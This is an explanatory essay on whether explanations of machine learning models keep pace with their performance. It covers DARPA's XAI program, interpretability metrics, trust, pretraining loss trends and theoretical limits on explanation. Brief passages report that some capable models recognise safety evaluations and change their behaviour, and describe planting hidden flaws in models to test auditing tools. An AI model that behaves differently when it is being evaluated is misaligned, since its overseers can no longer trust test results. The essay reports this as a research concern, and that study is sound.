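# Whether explanations of machine learning models keep pace with their performance, and what that means for trust

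## What the claim says and where it comes from

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit a large body of data, rather than writing the rules themselves. The adjusted function is called a trained model. Such models now read medical images, score loan applications and, in the case of large language models, write text and computer code. A related field, called explainable AI or interpretability, tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do. Many researchers hold that this field has fallen behind the models it studies. Some also conclude that people have no good reason to trust a model that nobody can explain.

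### What training settles and what it leaves open

A model takes an input x, such as the entries on a loan application, and computes an output f(x; θ), such as a probability of default. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress, training starts from arbitrary values of θ. The procedure runs examples through the function, measures the error as a single number, the loss L(θ), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

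θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and η is a small step size. The procedure repeats this step many times.

A person can read a model with three parameters. If a credit score is w₁ × income − w₂ × debt + w₃ × years in the job, each weight has a meaning because the designer placed it next to a named quantity. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units, and its parameters, which run to billions in a large language model, have no such labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the situation as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The designers choose the layout of the network, the data and the loss, but training sets the parameter values, and many different sets of values can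 fit the same data about equally well.

A model's performance is how well it does its tasks, as measured by accuracy, benchmark scores or prediction loss. These measures don't show how the model produces its outputs, and Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs can carry out very different computations. One may have learned something general while the other relies on a shortcut. For example, a scan classifier may rely on a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its images, and it will fail once the mark is gone.

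A black box here is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. The model need not be secret. Anyone who has its file can print every parameter and record its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, but they still lack a usable description of how it works. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that opacity depends on who is trying to understand the model: the same model can be opaque to developers who cannot follow the computation, to a medical specialist who cannot connect it to known biology, or to a patient who cannot make everyday sense of it.

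### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account that a person can use to understand why a model produced an output or how the model works. A rejected applicant wants to know about one prediction, and "your debt lowered the score more than anything else" may be enough. A bank regulator wants to know how the model treats applicants in general, including kinds of people who have not yet applied. Explaining many individual predictions does not answer the regulator's question, because each explanation holds only for the case it describes. Coverage is the share of a model's behavior or computation that people have explained.

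Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, such as a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree, are interpretable by design because a person can read their structure directly. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method applied after the model is trained. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the original model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model serves as the explanation of the prediction for that one input.

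An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model actually computed. A rule list is automatically faithful because its rules are the computation, but a post-hoc explanation can be plausible and wrong. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a readable stand-in for a real black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if it matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box. Their argument depends largely on their definition of explainable AI, which covers only second models and estimates of which input variables matter. That definition excludes another post-hoc method, in which researchers test the network itself by changing its activations and observing the effect on its output.

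### DARPA's program and its chart

The worry that explanations of AI systems lag behind their abilities took its best-known form in August 2016, when the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a program on explainable AI. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributed the problem partly to AI's success. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps, using symbols that people could more or less read, so a printout of the steps could serve as an explanation. Those systems were expensive to build and broke down in messy real-world conditions. Machine learning systems did better by building their own internal representations, but they no longer produced steps that people could read.

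DARPA wrote that there "is an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The next day, at a meeting for prospective applicants, the program's manager, Gunning, showed the chart that many people still have in mind when they speak of a trade-off (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). It has accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal one. Deep learning is at the upper left, decision trees are at the lower right, and about a dozen other techniques are scattered between them. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) gives the usual reasoning: large models tend to score best, but their many parameters, set by an automated procedure, make it hard to understand how they reach a decision. The paper also discusses the objections of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes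 the trade-off. Experiments on tables and images have since tested it.

Gunning's slide labels the chart "notional," and its axes have no units. Gunning and Aha reprinted it in 2019 as a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, where they also explained why explainability, the horizontal axis, would have been hard to measure. An explanation is only as effective as the help it gives a user, and finding that out takes psychological experiments, so no automatic measure would do. The chart also compares kinds of model at a single moment, so it doesn't show how fast anything is changing. To conclude from it that explanation is falling behind, one has to assume that practice keeps moving toward the upper left corner, which is a reasonable reading of the years since 2016.

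DARPA's program aimed to reduce the tension between performance and explainability, and its call sketched three ways of doing so. Deep explanation meant altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable internal representations. Interpretable models meant improving techniques whose models people can already read. Model induction meant experimenting on a finished black box to infer a simpler approximation, as LIME does. The program was meant to help end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to pursue a system's recommendation. Gunning's slides list six questions for such a user to ask the system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

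Work began in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. By 2019 the wording had softened a little, with Gunning and Aha writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek, who was managing the program when it ended in 2021, presented a technique called Guided Zoom, in which explanation had raised performance. Guided Zoom uses an explanation algorithm to find the evidence in an image behind a classifier's first guess, then compares it with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. If the two don't match, it can correct the guess. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

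These are modest gains on three sets of images, and they leave the network as hard to read as before. Still, they are evidence against the idea that adding explanation always reduces accuracy. Turek also reported on user studies with about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. His version of the chart was still marked "notional."

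Afroogh and colleagues judge the program's legacy more harshly. They say it brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and made models that are interpretable by design an afterthought. That is a fair criticism of much of the field, but it fits the 2016 call less well, since DARPA asked for interpretable models as one of three strategies.

### From a trade-off to an interpretability gap

Ten years after the call, a survey by Barez and colleagues, covering methods up to mid-2026, reframed the worry as an "interpretability gap", the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. "What models do" covers capabilities and behavior, while "how they do it" refers to internal mechanisms, so an explanation that satisfies users without improving their understanding of these mechanisms would not narrow the gap.

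The audience has changed too. DARPA had an analyst or a drone operator in mind, while Barez and colleagues write mainly for researchers and developers who want to know whether a model is safe, and who worry that it may behave well in testing and badly afterwards. The chart compared kinds of models, but the gap is between performance and explanation, which both change over time, so it can widen even while explanation improves every year.

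The survey is not entirely consistent about whether the gap is already widening. Its formal definition says the gap "risks widening" as models scale. A later passage on research costs treats the gap as already widening because capabilities grow faster than the tools for analyzing them can scale. One such tool already needs thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The survey cites a series of language models to show the growth in capabilities, but its introduction offers no measurement of the lag in understanding.

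### Three claims in one

When people say that explanation cannot keep up with AI, they may mean any of three things:

- The pace claim: performance is growing faster than explanation.
- The permanence claim: the gap between them cannot be closed.
- The trust claim: the gap makes trust in deployed models unjustified.

None of these claims implies another. A gap could widen for a decade and then close quickly if AI systems learned to do the explaining, or it could be permanent and stay the same size. The permanence claim is also ambiguous, because "closing" the gap might mean explaining the models that now exist or replacing them with models interpretable by design, and an obstacle to one need not be an obstacle to the other. Afroogh and colleagues argue that thorough testing can stand in for understanding as a basis for trust, and they give the example of acetaminophen, which physicians relied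 on for decades without a full account of how it works. Someone might also understand a model perfectly and not trust it, because they can see that it is no good.

The sources combine these claims in different ways. DARPA saw a real tension between accuracy and explainability, funded research to ease it, and considered explanation essential for users to trust AI systems appropriately. Barez and colleagues accept that explanations lag behind performance but not that the gap is permanent, calling the limits of current methods "open challenges but not fundamental barriers." They are undecided about trust. They ask whether anyone would still need to understand a model's mechanisms if its safety could be guaranteed by other means, and report that researchers have not agreed on an answer. Afroogh and colleagues, by contrast, think an explanation of a complex model cannot be both faithful and understandable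 to its users, but that users can do without one if qualified experts have verified the system's outputs.

### The trust people have and the trust they should have

The trust claim is about whether trust in AI is justified, so surveys of how much people trust AI do not bear on it directly. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on AI under risk and uncertainty, and trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies that reliance. Trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which users' expertise and personality, which are not properties of the system, significantly predicted their trust.

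Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make the distinction precise enough to test. They define trust in relation to a contract, which is something specific the model is trusted to do, such as be correct or not discriminate by race. A person trusts the model with respect to a contract if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it will not. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact keep the contract, and the trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test whether trust is warranted, an experimenter measures people's trust, secretly makes the model better or worse, and measures again. If a doctor trusts a model because its interface looks good, that trust will not change when the model gets worse, so it was unwarranted from the start, even if the model was excellent then.

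The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes a related distinction between trust that is justified, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and trust that is well-grounded, because its object really is trustworthy. Suppose a hospital adopts a model after a careful trial on its own patients, and the model then fails because of a fault that no reasonable trial would have caught. The hospital's trust was justified but not well-grounded. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) instead calls trust justified when a person's behavior suits the system's actual trustworthiness, and by that standard the hospital's trust was not justified. The evidence-based sense is more useful for judging deployed models, since people have to decide whether to rely on a system before they know how it will turn out. In this sense, trust is justified when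 it is supported by good evidence that the system will do what people rely on it to do.

An explanation can be evidence of that kind, but so can good results. Jacovi and colleagues compare a doctor who earns confidence by citing respectable studies with one who earns it through a long record of correct diagnoses. A model can likewise earn trust through reasoning that people can inspect and find sound, or through its results in tests and in use. The trust claim therefore also needs the premise that results alone are not enough. Jacovi and colleagues say that for results to justify trust, the test cases must resemble those the model will later meet, and passing must be possible only for a model that can keep its contract. Barez and colleagues doubt that behavioral tests can meet the second condition for the most capable models, some of which can recognize a safety evaluation and change their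 behavior in response.

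## How to compare the two rates of progress

Testing whether explanations keep pace with performance requires measuring both across successive generations of models. Even with perfect measurements, people could disagree about the result because "falling behind" has more than one meaning. Suppose a model has 100 distinct behaviors and a tool explains 25 of them. The next model has 200, and the tool explains 40, which is a larger number but a smaller share (20% instead of 25%).

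| | Earlier model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors | 100 | 200 |
| Explained | 25 | 40 |
| Unexplained | 75 | 160 |
| Coverage | 25% | 20% |

Explained behaviors rose by 15, which the tool's developers can truthfully report as progress. A critic would also be right to say that explanation is falling behind, because unexplained behaviors rose from 75 to 160 and coverage fell from 25% to 20%.

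Coverage falls whenever the total number of behaviors grows by a larger percentage than the number explained. Here the total grew by 100% and the number explained by 60%. The tool would have had to explain 50 of the next model's behaviors to hold coverage at 25%, and 125 to keep the unexplained remainder at 75. Any number between 50 and 125 would have increased both coverage and the remainder. Someone who fears that a single unexplained behavior could be dangerous has reason to watch the remainder. Coverage is the better test of the pace claim because it compares the growth of explanation with the growth of what there is to explain.

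The example is simpler than reality because it counts performance and explanation in the same unit. Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do, so researchers track performance in other ways.

### Prediction loss

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score this with the sentence "I really like chocolate." One gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

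L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(correct token)

A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 5% adds 3.0, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models. Its chief scientist argued for the measure in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), on the grounds that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. On Raschka's definition, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to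 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculates how fast the loss has been falling. It uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same code, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and held out of training. The paper plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model that appears on the same chart.

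The second line covers less than a year, so the factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The factor is large partly because the first line is so flat. The AI commentator Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The forum commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and that pace may not continue.

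Evidence from a second company partly fits this reading. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026 may account for some of the difference. The two companies tested on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

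There are doubts about the data too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Others object that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this on models whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, and the choice of text made little difference to his results, so the objection is probably minor.

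A more serious limit is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

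Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress isn't reflected in their loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date, using 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained. So about half of the progress in these models would not show up in a chart of their loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate holds for the leading closed models.

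### Task ability

Ivanov's scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The best score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, according to Epoch AI's table of leading models. In an analysis of a longer period, Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time AI companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason in writing before they answer.

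The two measures of performance therefore show progress speeding up at different times. Task scores began improving faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss began improving faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds no matching break in Epoch's index or in its own. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that gets more out of a long chain of reasoning can do better on benchmarks without predicting text any better.

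Other measures of task ability add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI tested four for acceleration and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Benchmark scores can also overstate ability. METR reported in its *Notes* (2026) that software maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

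The choice of units is also a problem. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people need for software tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Equal multiples of this unit are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

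Performance has risen on all of these measures, but how fast depends on the measure, and none of them shares a unit with any measure of explanation. A loss that falls seven times faster than before therefore does not show that explanation is behind. To compare the rates, researchers would need either a shared count, as in the coverage example, or a fixed test of explanation repeated on each new generation of models. If people using the best available tools pass that test less often with each generation, explanation is falling behind.

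Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki that would put this comparison to practical use. AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Companies can use loss to measure performance, but they have no equally simple number for understanding.

### Five yardsticks for explanation

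Coverage is the closest match to the pace claim, but its value depends on how researchers divide a model's conduct into behaviors. Arithmetic, for example, could count as one behavior or fifty. Coverage also gives a trivial behavior the same weight as a dangerous one. Researchers can avoid listing behaviors by measuring how much of the variation in a network's activations their tool accounts for. Barez and colleagues define unexplained variance as the average squared error of the tool's reconstruction of the activations, divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of 0.2 means that the tool accounts for 80% of the variation. This figure may overstate what people understand, because the tool can use components that nobody knows how to interpret. The remaining 20% may also contain the part that matters for safety.

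Researchers test faithfulness by intervening on the model. Suppose they think a certain circuit does a model's subtraction, and the model normally gets 90% of subtraction problems right. They replace the circuit's activations with neutral values, and the score drops to 18%. Barez and colleagues call the share of performance lost, here 1 − 18/90 = 0.8, the circuit's necessity. If the researchers instead neutralize everything except the circuit and the model still scores 63%, the circuit's sufficiency is 63/90 = 0.7. These scores show whether an account is right about the part of the model it describes, but not how much of the model it leaves out. They also don't show whether a person can use the account, since a printout of all the parameters would be perfectly faithful.

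The computing time and expert labor that each explanation takes affect whether explanations keep pace with performance, because they limit how many behaviors researchers can explain. In the coverage example, if each explanation had needed half as much time and labor, and twice as much of both had been available, the tool could have explained 100 of the next model's 200 behaviors, doubling coverage to 50%. However, a drop in the time and labor needed is not a sign of progress if the resulting explanations are wrong.

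People also cite the size of the largest model on which a method has worked. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Such results counter the complaint that interpretability works only on toy models. But model size is a poor guide to how much a method explains, since a method can run on a huge model and clarify only a small part of it. For example, one recent technique for reading activations is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

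The most direct way to measure progress in explanation is to test whether explanation tools help people with a practical task. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model, such as a hidden rule that makes it give bad advice on one subject, and ask investigators who don't know the flaw to find it. They then compare how often investigators succeed with the tool and without it, because skilled people may find the flaw just by questioning the model. If 70% succeed with the tool and 55% without it, the tool adds 15 percentage points to the success rate. It is hard to pass this test with an explanation that only sounds good. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident, and a tool can lead people to a flaw without showing them how the model works.

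### Why counts of papers and features mislead

Counting publications or discovered features is an easy but unreliable way to measure progress in explanation. A growing number of papers mainly shows that more people are working on the subject. Ten papers may analyze the same small model, and a paper that refutes an earlier explanation raises the count while reducing what researchers can claim to understand.

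Counts of features are hard to interpret for more technical reasons. Many come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers choose the length of the list before training, so they can raise the count by choosing a longer one. Barez and colleagues note that some features never activate, some duplicate others, and a single concept can split into several features. Different training runs can also produce different features for the same model. Even a list without these faults would give the meanings of individual features without explaining how the model uses them together. A count also doesn't show what share of a model's representations it covers, so a million features could be most of them or a tiny part.

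### Shared benchmarks

Progress in performance is easy to follow partly because many groups test their models on the same tasks. Explanation has fewer shared tests. Barez and colleagues list four for methods that study a network's internals:

- MIB sets standard tasks for judging the circuits and features that a method identifies.
- AxBench tests how well a method can steer a model toward a given concept.
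- RAVEL tests whether a method finds where a model represents a concept, by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changes accordingly.
- SAEBench is for sparse autoencoders. It scores their reconstructions and also their use in practical tasks, such as removing gender bias.

All four benchmarks compare methods. A better score shows that a newer method beats an older one on the benchmark's tasks, which may involve outdated models. It doesn't show that researchers understand a larger share of the newest models, so it doesn't refute the claim that explanations are failing to keep pace with performance.

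To make results easier to compare, Barez and colleagues propose that every study report on five dimensions. One is attribution faithfulness, the agreement between the importance a method assigns to a part of the network and the effect of changing that part. Another is completeness, which corresponds to coverage. Causal validity includes the tests of necessity and sufficiency, and a check that intervening on a part affects the target behavior more than other behaviors. Human interpretability is measured by whether people with an explanation predict the model's behavior better, or repair more of its errors, than people without one.

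Stability belongs with the five yardsticks above as a sixth. To measure it, researchers run the same method several times with different random starting values, or on reworded inputs, and compare the results. If two runs explain the same network differently, at least some of what each run found reflects the method rather than the model.

The proposed dimensions do not include cost or model size, although Barez and colleagues list cost among the framework's limitations. They warn that a full evaluation may be too expensive for large-scale studies, that tests with people are slow and subjective, and that a method can do well on factual recall and badly on reasoning. They also concede that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, and they offer the framework as a starting point for standardization. The expense makes the pace claim especially hard to test, because the newest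 and largest models, where the claim matters most, are also likely to be the most expensive to evaluate.

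## Theoretical limits on explaining complex models

According to the permanence claim, nobody can close the gap between performance and explanation. Failed attempts cannot prove this, since a better method may still appear, so defenders of the claim look to mathematics. Several theorems now establish limits on what explanations can do. Each relies on a particular definition of explanation, and most rule out less than their names suggest.

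### Explanation as compression

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats explaining a model as replacing a complicated function with a simpler one. Rao measures how complicated a function f is by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. A rule that approves every applicant who earns more than they owe has a very short program, while a table of a million unrelated answers has a long one because the program must list them all. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, since a program can include an interpreter for another language. No procedure can calculate K for every function, so it is more useful in proofs than for measuring real models.

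In this framework an explanation of a model f is a second function g that people can understand and that approximates f. Rao counts g as readable if K(g) is at most k, where k stands for how much a person can take in. The explanation error function gives the smallest error that any readable g can achieve:

ε_f(k) = min { error(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }

The error can be either the average disagreement over the inputs the model receives or the disagreement on the worst input. Raising k never increases the smallest achievable error, and that error reaches zero once k equals K(f), because the model can then serve as its own explanation.

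Rao's central result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g disagree on at least one input. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem is true almost by definition, and it guarantees only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input. A ten-page explanation of a scan classifier that was wrong about one scan in a billion would be consistent with it.

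A short program can also be hard for people to understand. A few dozen lines of code could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, given an astronomically long time to run. The perfect player therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, but someone who has read all the code still doesn't know why a particular move is best. The example also shows that great ability does not require high complexity.

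### How wrong a short explanation must be

For some functions the unavoidable error is large. Suppose coin tosses decide whether a function answers yes or no on each of 1,024 inputs (all the ways of answering ten yes/no questions). There are 2^1024 such functions but only about 2^200 explanations of 200 bits, so hardly any of them have a perfect explanation of that length.

The same kind of counting shows how often the best explanation will be wrong. Ignoring small corrections, about 2^824 functions differ from any given explanation on 252 inputs or fewer. Since 2^200 × 2^824 = 2^1024, the 200-bit explanations could just about cover all the functions if each could make up to 252 mistakes. With a limit of 240 mistakes, they would cover fewer than one function in 100,000. So even the best 200-bit explanation of a typical random function must be wrong on roughly a quarter of the inputs, compared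 with half for guessing.

Repeating the calculation for other lengths gives the following:

| Length of explanation | Lowest error for a typical random function | Inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (guessing) | 50% | 512 |
| 100 bits | 32% | 326 |
| 200 bits | 25% | 252 |
| 512 bits | 11% | 113 |
| 1,024 bits (the full table) | 0% | 0 |

Rao proves a similar result but overstates it. As written, the theorem implies an error of at least a quarter even for explanations nearly as long as the full table. That cannot be right, because with 10 yes/no questions, a 1,000-bit explanation can list all but 24 of the 1,024 answers. The proof supports the claim for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits, where n is the number of questions, or roughly 185 bits when n is 10.

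Trained models are not random functions, however. Nobody can learn a random function from examples, because its outputs on some inputs don't help predict its outputs on others. A model that does well on new cases must have learned regularities, which make a shorter description possible. Nobody knows how short a good description of a large language model could be. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave like random functions on some of their inputs, but the paper reports no experiments showing how often this happens.

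### Many inputs, and one case at a time

Rao also argues that explanations become longer as a model takes in more variables. The result concerns functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, called L-Lipschitz functions. One way to approximate such a function is to divide the range of each variable into m intervals, which cuts the input space into m^d cells for d variables, and to record one output per cell. With ten intervals per variable, three variables need 1,000 cells and ten variables need ten billion. To keep the error below δ, the table needs on the order of

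(L/δ)^d · log(L/δ)

bits, which grows exponentially with d.

This upper bound shows that a table of that size is enough, but a particular function may need far less. For example, a weighted sum of 1,000 variables is smooth, and 1,000 weights describe it. Rao offers a lower bound to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but it implies only that the length grows in proportion to d. Some smooth functions do need the full table, so the exponential growth is real for them. If a function has a small bump in every cell, pointing up or down at random, an accurate explanation has to record the direction of each bump.

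Rao shows that an explanation only has to be accurate where the data lie. Real inputs often vary in far fewer ways than their number of variables suggests. Photographs of faces, for example, vary in far fewer ways than random pixels. If data with 1,000 variables lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the formula is about 10 instead of 1,000.

A local explanation, which covers only cases similar to one given input, can be shorter still. If a lender's model gives an applicant a default probability of 0.30, and gives everyone sufficiently similar a probability within 0.02 of that, then the single number 0.30 approximates the model to within 0.02 for all of them. Rao claims that local explanations also stay short for larger neighborhoods of similar cases, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store a separate output for each part of the neighborhood, so it is sound only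 for small neighborhoods.

The number 0.30 also shows a weakness in defining explanation as approximation, since it is accurate but gives the applicant no reason for the score. LIME's local models are more useful because they estimate how changing each variable affects the output.

### Rao's three-way conflict

Rao concludes from these results that no system of regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible explanation error all at once. Regulators would have to limit how complex models may become, accept some error, or give up on explanations that people can understand. Rao applies the argument to laws that require explanations.

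The proof assumes that people can take in only a limited number of bits and that unrestricted models will exceed this limit. By the Complexity Gap Theorem, any readable explanation of such a model then disagrees with it on at least one input. To show that the disagreement is more than negligible, Rao measures error on the single worst input. An explanation of a yes/no classifier that fails on one input in a billion therefore has the maximum possible error, though its average error is only a billionth. For a model that outputs a probability, the worst disagreement might be in the last decimal place, which nearly anyone would call negligible.

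The argument also assumes that more capable models are more complex, but the chess example shows this is not always true. The conflict may still exist for the models companies build. To show that it does, researchers would have to measure how average error falls as explanations get longer.

### Inaccurate explanations that still help

Even if every readable explanation of a complex model is wrong somewhere, such explanations may still be worth having, as Fleisher (2022) argued in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* before Rao's paper appeared. He was answering what he calls the rationalization objection, that post-hoc methods such as LIME give people a false impression of understanding. Critics point out that the simple model such a method fits computes a different function from the black box and does not always reproduce its outputs. Fleisher accepts both points but rejects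 the conclusion, because scientific models have the same two faults.

His simplest example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law assumes that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is more accurate, but a student who learns the simpler law still comes to understand something about gases. Biologists make even less realistic assumptions to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbors. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove complications that would otherwise hide how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

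Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealizations. Fleisher looks for distortions that make a model simple enough to follow, make clear which factors don't matter, and highlight the causal pattern people want to know about. The model must also predict well, since many false models are simple. He thinks LIME can meet these conditions. In a well-known case, a classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, and LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background. LIME's model of the classifier was much too simple to be accurate in general, but it revealed a fault that would have made the classifier fail on other photographs.

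Fleisher's reply is a convincing answer to the claim that an explanation must be perfectly faithful to be useful. It is a weaker defense of the explanations people actually get. As he notes, physicists know when the ideal gas law is close to the truth, but a loan applicant reading a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when that explanation is accurate. Fleisher also concedes that current methods often give conflicting results about which variables mattered for the same prediction, and that good uses of them may be rare for now.

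He mentions that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter had noticed the same similarity to scientific models and considered it a reason for doubt. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and addresses the resulting problem of how to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations.

### Scores for input variables

Many post-hoc methods use feature attribution, which gives each input variable, or "feature", a score for its contribution to a prediction. Two popular methods are SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the variables, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such scores can be useless for questions people commonly use them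 to answer, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant.

Their main theorem covers any method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. The method is complete if the scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs:

Σ score_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

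It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Even when a model uses only one variable, a score that satisfies completeness may not show how changing that variable would affect the output. Suppose two models rate applicants by income alone, a higher rating is better, and both give a certain applicant 0.50. Near her income, one model's rating rises with income and the other's falls. Completeness requires income's score to equal her rating minus the model's average rating over the baseline. If both averages are 0.50, both scores are zero, and she cannot tell from them whether earning more would help. If the rising model instead averaged 0.80 because it gave higher ratings to people with very different incomes, her income would get a score of −0.30, although earning a little more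 would still raise her rating.

The theorem generalizes this. Suppose a user looks at the score and decides whether the model is rising or falling near x. If the class of possible models is rich enough, the user's success rates on the hardest rising model and the hardest falling model add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, because they can have any slope near x and still behave far from x in whatever way produces a given score.

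This result concerns the hardest models, and the ones that training produces might be easier to explain. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, on average over a family of very simple one-variable curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. Their experiments on real networks mostly agree with the theory.

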